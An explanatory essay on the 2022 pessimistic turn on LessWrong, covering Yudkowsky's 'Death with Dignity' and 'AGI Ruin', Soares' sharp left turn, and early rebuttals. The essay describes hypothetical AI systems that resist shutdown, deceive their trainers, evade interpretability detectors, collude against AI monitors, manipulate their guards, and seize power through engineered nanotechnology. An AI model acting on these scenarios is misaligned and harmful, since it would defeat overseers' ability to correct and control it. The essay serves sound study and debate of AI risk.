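# The 2022 pessimistic turn on LessWrong and the optimist response to it

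## What did people on LessWrong think about AI risk before 2022?

LessWrong is an internet forum about reasoning that has long been one of the main places where people argue over whether advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. In 2022 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published two posts there arguing that advanced AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and talk of very high odds of catastrophe spread on the site. Researchers from the same community, several of whom worked on an account of learning they named shard theory, answered with long rebuttals, most of them in 2023. One can read the episode as group polarization, the tendency of discussion to push a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned, or as a healthy argument about a hard question. Either way, it matters what people believed beforehand, and Yudkowsky at least was deeply pessimistic well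 before 2022.

### The forum, its readers and its votes

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009, and his early essays on probability, bias and AI, the "Sequences", remain the site's shared reading. Most readers are in their twenties and thirties, and more than half work or study in computing. Many never open an account. Many also found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Yudkowsky, and came because they liked his way of thinking, so his arguments met a friendlier audience there than they would have elsewhere.

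Readers use karma votes to rate whether a post or comment is worth reading. These votes move the item up or down the page and change the author's karma total. Comments can also receive agreement votes, which record whether voters think the comment is right and don't affect its position or the author's karma. A comment with high karma and negative agreement is one that readers thought worth reading but wrong. Members can cast strong votes, and a single one can shift a score by ten points, so neither score shows how many people voted. The LessWrong team tested new ways of voting on selected threads, including *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), before extending agreement votes to all new comment threads on 24 June 2022. Most older threads have only karma, so a high score there may mean that readers found a comment true, interesting or some mixture of the two.

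The Alignment Forum is a smaller, stricter sister site of LessWrong for researchers. It opened in 2018 and replaced an earlier forum for mathematical work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley had helped to build, according to MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018). The LessWrong team runs both sites on one database, and Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts to the forum. In 2021 only some 50 to 100 people, from organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, could post there without review. The forum's administrators described alignment as a problem of "unknown (or at least unagreed upon)" difficulty in the FAQ that includes *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* They recommended four introductions to newcomers, one from MIRI and the others by Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, who all argued with Yudkowsky in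 late 2021.

### The terms of the argument

Most of the dispute concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, or at least not to cause catastrophe. The task exists because nobody writes a modern AI's behaviour line by line. Engineers start with a neural network, in effect a very long list of numbers that turns an input into an output. They then train it by gradient descent, which means measuring how wrong the outputs are, nudging each number in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating. The finished network may work very well, but its makers cannot simply look at the numbers and see what it has learned.

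In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces answers, people say which they prefer, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, gave an example in MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the log of a conversation from November 2021. In his example, the system is shown an email or a tweet and writes a reply, and the user judges the result. Shah also used the term "p(doom)" without explaining it. It means a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though speakers differ on which event they mean and by when.

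The arguments about AI risk on LessWrong relied on two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. As a small example, if someone flips the sign of the score that a chess program maximises, its search will find the worst move instead of the best, with no loss of skill. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help with most goals. A program that manages a hospital's supplies and one that trades shares have different aims, but both can do more with extra computing power, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off.

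Together these ideas explain how a very capable AI could be dangerous without malice, but not how likely that is. Orthogonality is about which minds are possible, so someone can accept it completely and still expect gradient descent to produce a fairly benign one.

### Theory first, or the models at hand

Before it turned towards public campaigning, MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, worked on theory. Its researchers wanted to understand mathematically what an agent is before anyone built a powerful one. They worked on the shutdown problem, for example. Suppose an AI always picks the action with the highest expected score. If it expects a higher score from carrying on than from being shut down, it gains by disabling the off switch. If it expects a higher score from being shut down, it gains by getting somebody to press the switch. Making the two scores equal removes both motives, but then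 the AI has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky calls an AI that accepts correction "corrigible". He told Shah that MIRI's staff and workshop guests had tried and failed to find a sensible mathematical description of a corrigible AI that would accept shutdown without seeking it.

Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, instead supposed that AGI might come from roughly the methods already in use and asked how to align it. He called this approach "prosaic" alignment because it doesn't depend on an unknown breakthrough. In iterated amplification, his best-known proposal, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model. Engineers then train a new model to produce the team's answers more quickly, the new model helps with harder questions, and the process repeats. The hope is that people stay in charge at every step, using their own judgment,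 as the models become more capable.

The two traditions overlapped more than this suggests. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger said his biggest project of the year was probably an overview of the eleven leading prosaic proposals.

### MIRI gives up on its main project

In that update, published in December 2020, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that a mostly unpublished research programme begun three years earlier had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The programme had sought new foundations for AI that didn't rely on gradient descent and would let people follow the AI's thinking. It was a large effort by the standards of the field at the time. MIRI (2019) reported that donors had helped the institute double its alignment research team in two years,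 and that it expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020. Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because they thought the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the programme, and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told supporters that the institute was looking for "new angles of attack". A MIRI employee, commenting on the fundraiser in MIRI (2025), later wrote that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

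Soares was unsure whether MIRI's research had failed because of poor execution, flaws in the underlying theory, or the difficulty of the subject. Only the difficulty of the subject would count heavily against everyone else's chances. Readers who regarded MIRI as the most serious group in the field could reasonably take its failure as evidence that the problem was very hard, while those who had always doubted the attempt to replace gradient descent could just as reasonably conclude that MIRI had chosen the wrong approach. MIRI's leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most proposals from elsewhere, even after their own work had disappointed them.

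### The conversations of late 2021

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of invited researchers, nearly all anonymous, in a chat that MIRI (2021) published on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought the remaining option was to hope for a "miracle", meaning that some part of his picture of the world would turn out wrong, and to prepare for it by trying to "die with more dignity". About seven months after the chat, the same phrase made his April 2022 post notorious.

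His reasons were mainly technical. He argued that once one group can build AGI, others will be able to within three months to two years, and sooner or later one of them will run a lethal version. The first group therefore has to use its AGI to stop the rest, and an AI powerful enough to do that is very hard to align. He thought developers can train an AI safely only while it is too weak to fool or hurt them, but the training has to keep working later, when one bad output would kill everyone.

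Yudkowsky expected the lesson not to hold, and offered an analogy from arithmetic. If a young AI were trained to answer that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, then made vastly more capable without retraining, its general arithmetic ability would probably override the patch. He predicted that training a weak AI not to manipulate people would likewise leave a surface patch on a general ability to plan, which would override it. One anonymous participant replied that this depends on how deep the patch goes. They argued that an AI useful enough to solve complex problems for people would already need deep patches, and that its designers would probably catch a tendency to subvert their main goals early on. Yudkowsky answered that concealment is a useful strategy for a clever enough system, so good behaviour at a weak level proves little. His answer has some force, but it makes the theory harder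 to test, because reassuring behaviour from existing models is then very little evidence against it.

Yudkowsky was scathing about other people's research. He said Christiano was trying to have real foundational ideas, "and they're all wrong", and most of the remaining work seemed to him fake, pointless or predictable. He objected to iterated amplification because gradient descent copies imperfectly, so the fast model would not faithfully imitate the slow process it was supposed to copy.

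MIRI also arranged a longer series of written conversations that autumn. The participants listed in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* included Ngo (by then at OpenAI), Christiano, Shah, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They had thought about alignment for years and took the danger seriously, but they did not share Yudkowsky's confidence.

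Ngo doubted that the ability to do science has to come with a drive to achieve things in the world. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do various reasoning tasks but behaved very little like an agent. According to summaries that MIRI compiled, he expected narrow AI to surpass people in many kinds of scientific research, and he placed some hope in rewarding systems for doing well on bounded tasks. Yudkowsky thought that doing powerful science and taking over the world had about as much in common as driving red cars and driving blue ones. He argued that nobody can train a system to drive red cars superbly without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones. Ngo wanted to know what this shared core was and what could be predicted from it in advance. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not had much luck explaining it to Ngo or anyone else.

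Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how quickly AI would become powerful. Christiano held that the essential technology for AGI already existed in models like GPT-3, and that more computing power would increase its impact gradually and predictably over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that it would probably arrive by surprise, and that it would very quickly become able to save or destroy the world. He expected it to resemble MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, more than GPT-3, since MuZero improves when it gets more computing power to plan with. Speed matters to p(doom) because a gradual transition lets researchers learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky thought the first critical failure would leave no chance to try again.

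Shah came closest to isolating the disagreement. He proposed, without much confidence, training an AI on human judgments in safe settings and hoping that what it learned would carry over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky objected that the dangerous settings would be unlike anything in the training. Shah agreed but said that this was not a strong reason to expect disaster. Yudkowsky conceded the point, since humans evolved on the savannah and still managed to work in space, and narrowed his claim to say that the AI's skill at planning would carry over but its corrigibility would not. Soares had explained why by comparing such an AI's plan to one for keeping a laser on a distant target in all weather. That plan must correct for obstacles such as fog and mirrors, and it would correct for a person reaching for the off switch in the same way.

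Shah was not convinced that skilled planning and deference have to conflict. He gave the example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI starts out uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. Such a system would ask questions and avoid irreversible steps because doing so raises its expected score. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that it would defer only until it became confident, and that if its designers gave it the wrong starting assumptions, it would stop deferring while it was still wrong. Shah conceded that the design would not protect against such a mistake. He still held that the proposals under discussion were not safe, but were "not overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe" either.

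It is harder to say how many LessWrong readers leaned each way, because MIRI picked the participants and nobody took a vote. Estimates in a 2021 survey of risk researchers ranged widely. Steve Omohundro, who asked questions under his own name in the September chat, agreed with most of Yudkowsky's specific points but was "much more optimistic", largely because he trusted mathematical proof as a way to constrain AI. Another researcher, Andrew Critch, warned Yudkowsky that pessimism about cooperation between AI companies could be self-fulfilling, and Yudkowsky put the warning at the top of the published chat. The last of the conversations came out at the end of February 2022, and MIRI invited readers in its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) to question the participants on LessWrong that week. Yudkowsky published the first of his two posts about a month later, on 1 April.

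## What did "Death with Dignity" and "AGI Ruin" argue?

In "Death with Dignity", posted in April 2022, Yudkowsky told readers that humanity was going to lose and advised them how to think and behave in the meantime, but he only sketched his reasons. He gave the technical reasons about nine weeks later, on 5 June, in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Researchers who had followed the long conversations of the previous winter already knew many of them, but most people hadn't followed those conversations. In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026), a LessWrong member recalls that younger readers outside the San Francisco Bay Area first saw all the arguments for doom in one place in 2022.

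### A goal for people who expect to lose

Yudkowsky titled the April post like a press release, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He opened by saying that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He illustrated what he expected with a story about the work of Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. Suppose Olah's methods one day let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system in training might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do, but nobody knows, because spotting a bad plan doesn't tell anyone how to build a system that won't make one. The warning is uncertain and rivals are close behind, so the managers carry on, and the signal soon disappears. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Yudkowsky expected Facebook's AI lab to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

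Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of survival was so low that doubling it would only move it "from 0% to 0%", and that few people can stay motivated by trying to raise it. He therefore suggested the more reachable goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. In his terms, a species dies with more dignity if its engineers hear a clear warning and go ahead anyway than if they never look for the danger.

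He also saw dignity as preparation for a "miracle," which in the September 2021 chat meant an error in his own picture of the world, but he didn't expect such an error to help. He wrote that someone who is badly wrong about rocketry usually finds that the rocket explodes sooner, not that it flies perfectly on half the fuel. The comparison works better for a builder who has overlooked a difficulty than for someone predicting failure, since a mistake in the reasons for expecting failure would normally be good news.

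Readers took the advice in opposite ways. The commenter AI_WAIFU objected that adopting dignity as the goal was emotionally the same as giving up, whatever the odds. Another wrote that the post, along with a report on a rival research plan, had finally convinced them to work on alignment.

### Survival measured in bits

Yudkowsky's mathematical definition of "dignity" depends on what he called the logistic success curve. He had explained the curve in a dialogue about computer security, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). In the dialogue, an investor asks a security expert to rescue a badly led drone company. The expert puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000 to 1 and thinks tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success would be five times higher but would still round to 0.0%. A project that starts with a 15% chance is on a steeper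 part of the curve, and good advice might raise its chance to 30% or even 80%.

Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that number. In base 2, doubling the odds adds one unit, or one bit, to the log odds. A graph of probability against log odds is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so one bit changes the probability of survival very little when that probability is close to 0 or 1. A project that doubles humanity's odds of survival adds one bit of dignity anywhere on the curve.

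A survival probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. One bit doubles the odds to 2 to 999, or about 0.2%. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and one bit makes them 2 to 1, or about 67%. The same bit therefore adds about 0.1 percentage points in the first case and nearly 17 in the second. Ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024, which would raise a 0.1% chance to slightly better than even. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity would survive if enough projects made contributions of this kind, but he expected only a handful of such projects, along with more bad news.

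Log odds are a sensible way to track progress when the percentages barely move, but they are a poor guide to how much an effort is worth. A one-bit gain from 50% saves about 167 times as many lives in expectation as a one-bit gain from 0.1%. Yudkowsky's behaviour fitted this. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50%, had partly burned himself out, and was now taking some time off. But rounding a small gain to "0% to 0%" hides its value, because with eight billion people alive, a tenth of a percentage point is worth about eight million lives in expectation.

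### Convenient assumptions and comforting lies

Much of the April post is a series of questions and answers in which Yudkowsky tried to stop readers from reacting badly to what he had told them. One imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world. Critics say it can't work, but the reader proposes to act as though it will, because if the critics are right everyone will die anyway. This sounds reasonable in terms of expected value, since the reader's choices matter only if the scheme succeeds.

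Yudkowsky thought this misdescribes the worlds in which people survive. He expected those worlds to contain people who had kept an accurate picture of their situation and were ready when something unexpected went right. The specific lucky break someone has bet on is much less likely to be the one that happens. He added that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of less than 1%, and probably hasn't noticed. Desperate schemes also use up money and effort, and can do direct harm.

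These points hold up even for a reader much more hopeful than Yudkowsky. He supported them with a harsher claim that is harder to accept. He wrote that in a field as new and unforgiving as alignment, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working really has a 0% chance, and one that seems certain to work has perhaps a 50% chance. He compared alignment with rocket prototypes and computer security, where first attempts often fail, but he gave no data to show that the odds should be lowered this much. A reader who lowers them this much will reject nearly every proposal before examining it.

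Another imaginary reader asked whether it would be kinder to tell everyone that things are fine, or shrewder to exaggerate the hope and raise money that way. Yudkowsky answered that if good people lie, others can't learn anything from what they say, and good people can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. If a real chance of survival then appeared, they would need the public to believe them after giving it reason not to. He also opposed breaking other ethical rules for the cause. He argued that people who imagine a crime would save the world tend to leave out its ordinary consequences, such as the loss of trust, so they would do wrong and the world would end anyway. He opposed public panic too, because it would associate belief in the danger with people who can't control themselves.

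### Was it an April Fool's joke?

"Death with Dignity" appeared on 1 April. Yudkowsky said he wanted to leave an easy line of retreat for people who might react badly, and the date provided one. In the last set of questions, a reader asks whether the post is all an April Fools' joke. "Why, of course!" he replies, and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. The reader is relieved, then confused, and asks how to decide which world to live in. Yudkowsky answers that the reader should work out what is true and let nothing else count. The joke also meant that a careful reader could not be sure whether MIRI had adopted a new policy.

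In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, explained that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest was sincere, although "0%" was a loose way of speaking. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it didn't require its staff to share Yudkowsky's estimate or his way of coping with it. When Bensinger had surveyed them a year earlier, the five researchers who replied gave probabilities of disaster of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers may not represent the whole team, but they show that not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

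Bensinger also described how the leaders' views had changed. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares grew more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, and he put humanity's chances in double digits before later lowering them again. Bensinger guessed that by 2022 Soares and Yudkowsky had moved over the years from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", and had come to think that more candid conversation would help. If that is right, the main change in 2022 was that they spoke more openly.

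### What would count as success?

Yudkowsky described the June post as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". It has 43 numbered points, and he assumed that readers already accepted orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Before starting the list, he set a very low standard for success, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He would accept an AGI that performed some enormous useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for a mathematical proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly.

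Critics therefore can't answer Yudkowsky by saying he demands perfection. He claimed that even this much is out of reach on the current course. He added that nearly all of the difficulty lies in making extinction less than certain, and that a team that managed this could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. He gave no separate argument for this claim, which leaves little room for moderate outcomes.

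Yudkowsky expected alignment to have simple, sturdy solutions, but he expected people to run out of time before finding them. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of a simple solution came from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a complicated S-shaped function inside each artificial neuron, which made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers eventually switched to a far simpler function called ReLU, which works much better and just leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

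### One try, and no safe way to avoid it

The argument starts from the claim that AI will not stop at human ability. Yudkowsky cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This is good evidence that human skill is not a natural limit. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play it millions of times, so the claim that AI will improve as freely in science or politics is an inference.

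Yudkowsky then argued that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone without already controlling factories or armies. In his example, the AI orders proteins from commercial laboratories by email, pays or persuades someone to mix them, and uses the result to build self-copying machines that spread around the planet and strike everybody at once. He meant this as a lower bound on what a much cleverer mind could do. The example relies on theoretical work about nanotechnology that no one has built. The broader argument does not require nanotechnology, but it does require some route to overwhelming power that people could not block.

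Yudkowsky argued that practically all of the lethal danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try" at aligning a system strong enough to kill everyone. Researchers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but a fatal mistake with this one would leave nobody to try again. Science normally advances through failed guesses, and he thought people would solve alignment within a century if they had unlimited retries. He also thought they faced a deadline, because he expected rivals to catch up with the leading group within about two years.

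By definition, nobody can retry after extinction, but how much people can learn from earlier, survivable failures is an open question. Christiano emphasized this question in his reply two weeks later. The answer depends largely on the speed of the transition, which he and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about.

Yudkowsky argued that developers couldn't avoid the test by building only weak systems. A sponge is very safe too, he said, but building one doesn't stop another company from building something lethal six months later. He called an action large enough to stop everyone else a "pivotal act". His stock example was burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI companies use for training. He said he didn't advocate this and offered it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would require.

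He also denied that there is any weak pivotal act, one that an AI could perform while still too limited to be dangerous. He argued that if people could work out such an act themselves, they could do it today. Otherwise they would need an AI that finds plans they could not, and he thought such an AI would no longer be weak enough to be safe. His evidence was this reasoning and the lack of a convincing example from anyone.

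The reasoning is weaker against a slower rescue, in which modest AI systems might each help a little with safety research, security and politics, and no single act would be needed. Governments might also stop the race themselves. Yudkowsky said that restraint by the leading companies would only delay the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. But *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* argues that determined governments could hold back the most advanced models for much longer than two years, because building them now takes so many people and so much equipment.

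### Why safe training might not carry over

If developers do need a powerful AGI, they can train it safely only while it is weak, as Yudkowsky had argued in the September chat, and its good behaviour then has to carry over to situations in which it could kill them. Machine learning researchers call this gap a distributional shift, because the inputs a system receives in use differ from those it was trained on. Yudkowsky thought a huge amount of the danger comes from this shift.

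The gap is wider for tasks like building nanotechnology, because a million failed attempts would be too expensive. An AI that succeeds at such a task must therefore apply what it has learned elsewhere to something new, and its alignment must generalize just as far. An AI also faces no real decision about whether to overpower its makers while it has no chance of doing so, and the first time it faces one may be the first time it would win. Researchers can simulate that decision in a toy setting and train the AI not to take over, but Yudkowsky expected this to produce local patches that would fail in a more intelligent system.

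In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky roughly estimated how many alignment problems deception could hide. Some problems show up in weak systems and others only in stronger ones. If deliberate deception appears around the middle of that order, about half of the problems will first appear in systems that can already hide them. The estimate depends on deception's place in the order, which he guessed for lack of better information.

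Systems do sometimes fail when conditions change, so this part of the argument has an empirical basis. But *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* objects that it relies mostly on phrases such as "far out-of-distribution" without saying how far is too far. A company that releases a series of slightly stronger models needs its safeguards to work only from each model to the next. Yudkowsky expected fast gains in ability to break many safeguards at once, and if those gains don't come, this part of his case is much weaker.

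### Why training might not set the goal

A training process that rewards exactly the right thing may still produce a system that pursues something else. Alignment researchers distinguish the outer target, which the training process scores, from the inner goal, which the finished system pursues. Yudkowsky's main evidence that the two can differ was human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, a standard biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. It gave people hunger, sexual desire and affection, which helped them pass on their genes in the conditions of the time. It didn't give them a wish to maximise their genetic fitness, and when they became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception.

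Yudkowsky argued that modern humans' behavior roughly served the spread of their genes for most of the species' history, even after farming began, and stopped doing so reliably only during a rapid burst of technology. An observer who checked in any earlier century would have found little to worry about.

This argument is an analogy from a single case. Yudkowsky knew this, and replied that evolution is the only process ever observed to produce general intelligence, so people who set it aside should explain why. He also said there seemed to be deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again. Quintin Pope, a shard theory researcher, later argued that evolution and gradient descent differ in the ways that matter to the analogy.

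He also argues, without relying on evolution, that a system could learn its outer target perfectly and still go wrong because the target is flawed. Human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an answer that sounds right to one that is right. A system that learned to maximise their ratings would learn to exploit those mistakes, and a powerful one could get even higher ratings by deceiving the raters or taking control of the ratings.

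Yudkowsky also gave a reason why ability should spread further than good behaviour. If an AI has false beliefs about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects them, whatever the subject. In his words, reality "hits back". Nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits the training examples but goes wrong elsewhere. For example, an engineer with mistaken ideas about steel will see the bridge fall, but one who wants to build it in the wrong place can still build it well.

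Yudkowsky saw two broad approaches to building a safe AI and expected both to fail on the first try. Developers could build an AI that wants what humanity would want after long reflection, but he thought such a goal was too complicated to teach at the first attempt. Or they could build a corrigible AI, which would let people correct it or shut it down. He thought this was easier but still lethally hard, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown ("you can't bring the coffee if you're dead"), and he cited MIRI's failure to solve the shutdown problem.

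### Why inspection would not be enough

If training can't guarantee the right goal, developers might look inside the system to check which goal it has. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea what was going on inside a neural network's "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers. A graph of which words a model is attending to doesn't reveal whether it is planning to kill anyone. His claim was about the state of research in 2022, and new tools could overturn it.

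His other objections would apply even to good tools. One, which he had made in his April story about Olah's methods, was that a warning does not fix the problem. Another was that training an AI until a detector stops finding bad thoughts partly rewards better thoughts and partly rewards bad thoughts that the detector misses. This follows from how optimisation works, and the harder developers train against the detector, the less they can trust it.

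Yudkowsky also doubted that developers could judge an AI by its words or its plans. He argued that an AI that wants to mislead them can choose its words to do so, and that any plan they could check completely would have to come from an AI weaker than they are in that field. He was equally doubtful about having AIs monitor each other. Suppose one AI secretly wants to make paperclips, and it checks machine designs by another that secretly wants to make staples. The staple-maker could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves its designs, and the paperclip-maker would gain by accepting. This scenario assumes that both systems can reason reliably about each other's code, so it gives little reason to expect collusion between systems that can't.

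Yudkowsky also doubted that confining the AI would work, because he thought a superintelligence could manipulate its guards by methods they would not recognise. In his view, people understand their own minds about as poorly as a thirteenth-century engineer would understand an air conditioner. The engineer could study the design and still not see why cold air comes out, because the machine uses physical laws unknown at the time.

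### A field that he thought was off course

In the last seven points, Yudkowsky argued that researchers were not about to solve these problems. He wrote that fields usually learn when confident young people fail and become cautious veterans who warn the next generation. For example, the organisers of a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College expected a selected group of scientists to make a significant advance on machine language and reasoning in a couple of months, and later researchers learned from their disappointment. But if the first serious failure kills everyone, no veterans will be left to pass on the lesson.

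Yudkowsky said that most AI safety researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that a billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise. He knew of no plan that held up after he pointed out its flaws. He also thought it was a bad sign that he was still the one writing the list after twenty-one years on the problem and in poor health, which he said was "not what surviving worlds look like".

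This is the hardest part of "AGI Ruin" to check, because outsiders can't easily test whether anyone else could have written the list. Readers who accept Yudkowsky's description of the field also have a reason to discount its more hopeful members. He did write that some of his analysis was bound to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction".

### Which steps does the conclusion need?

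A list of 43 lethal problems can give the impression that there are 43 separate ways to die, so that a critic who refutes ten of them has achieved little. That is true of points that support the same claim. It isn't true of the claims themselves, because the conclusion needs several of them to hold together. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a version with premises and a conclusion, Bensinger, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), supplied one. He reduced the case to these premises, the first three of which describe what happens by default, without breakthroughs:

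1. An AI with human-level scientific ability that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival will want to kill everyone if it can.
2. Such an AI will not value human survival.
3. Developers will soon make such systems capable enough to succeed.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come in time, these defaults make extinction very likely.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

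Bensinger spoke only for himself and stressed that the real case is a judgment of probability drawn from many kinds of evidence, but his version still shows what a critic has to deny. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the claims that early AGI will be able to defeat humanity, that safe training will fail to carry over, and that someone will run the dangerous system before others find a remedy. He could drop nanotechnology, the paperclip bargain or the example of evolution and keep his conclusion, although without evolution he would have much less support for premise 2.

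Yudkowsky's degree of confidence matters as much as the direction of his conclusion. If an argument has five necessary steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, all five are only about 59% likely to hold. To reach 90% overall, each step needs to be about 98% likely. Someone can therefore agree with most of the list, as many of Yudkowsky's critics did, and still end up with a very different p(doom). To defend his confidence, Yudkowsky has to argue that each step is close to certain because so many separate difficulties support it.

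### The sharp left turn

Later in June 2022, Soares published the best-known version of the claim that training fails to carry over, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected that a team would eventually build an AI that suddenly worked well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, biological engineering and psychology, and that its good behaviour would turn out to be shallow at the same time. He called this the "sharp left turn".

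Soares invented a company named OpenMind to show how this would look to the people building the AI. Its staff train an AI in video games and simulations to follow goals described in English, to leave a game when a designated character tells it to, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. It answers moral questions as well as any others, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes generally capable. The training that taught it to reason accurately still works, but the training that taught it to accept shutdown no longer does, and it starts to deceive its makers when that is useful.

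Soares explained the difference by comparing general competence to an "attractor well", a hollow into which things roll from many directions. Many kinds of training push an AI towards general competence because the same logic of accurate thinking and good planning underlies very different tasks. But competence doesn't determine an AI's goals, and Soares saw no similar well that would draw them towards the ones its makers intended. He also expected competence to weaken earlier safeguards, because of instrumental convergence.

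The sharp left turn doesn't require an AI to rewrite its own code. Soares pointed out that humans far surpassed other animals in measures such as air speed and cargo weight, even though they can't redesign their brains. He relied on the same evolutionary case as Yudkowsky, so the image of the two hollows clarifies the claim but adds little independent evidence for it.

In a follow-up, Soares went through other people's research plans and argued that most of them assumed this problem away. He credited the researcher Vivek Hebbar with an obvious objection, that every training step can teach an AI both how to achieve things and what to achieve, so ability and alignment should improve together if the scoring is right. Soares replied that many of the gains will come from outside the training process. Most of what modern people can do comes from culture and textbooks, not from their genes, and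 he expected an AI to pick up abilities in a similar way without a matching improvement in its goals. Whether he was right depends on how AI systems gain their abilities, which researchers can study.

Soares was less fatalistic about the science than Yudkowsky's April post might suggest. He considered alignment a normal scientific problem, perhaps no harder than others that humanity has solved, and said he was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the hard part. But he admitted that his theory had an "inconvenient property". He expected AI systems to keep improving on tests of good behaviour before the turn, so he would not count their improvement as evidence against him, and doubters would probably remain unconvinced until it was too late. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might an AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without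 any sharp turn, although he could not specify those thresholds in advance.

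## How did other alignment researchers answer in 2022?

People who shared much of Yudkowsky's worry began to disagree with him publicly within days of the April post. Jeffrey Ladish, a LessWrong member working on AI risk, objected to the slogan that month. In June Paul Christiano answered the list of lethalities, and in August eight members of DeepMind's alignment team published their verdicts on it. They mostly objected to Yudkowsky's confidence or to what he told people to do about the danger, though hardly any of them thought the danger was imaginary.

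### Grief, hope and "playing to your outs"

Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should try to raise its log odds of survival. But he found the name "dying with dignity" demotivating because it usually describes terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. His alternative came from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a player who is far behind will almost always lose by trying to limit the damage. It is better to work out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and play so as to be ready if one turns up. For AI, Ladish thought this might mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, such as a research strategy that might work or a policy that would slow the race.

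Ladish considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, approached in a different frame of mind. Several commenters feared that the new frame would bring back the mistake Yudkowsky had warned against, betting everything on a convenient assumption. A card player can count the outs left in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, and someone fixed on one way can ruin others without noticing. Another commenter pointed out that any win beats any loss in a card game, whereas in life a drastic action might be justified if it improved the odds of survival by 2% but not if it improved them by 0.02%. Ladish replied that he worried more about people who had stopped trying to find good plans. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail.

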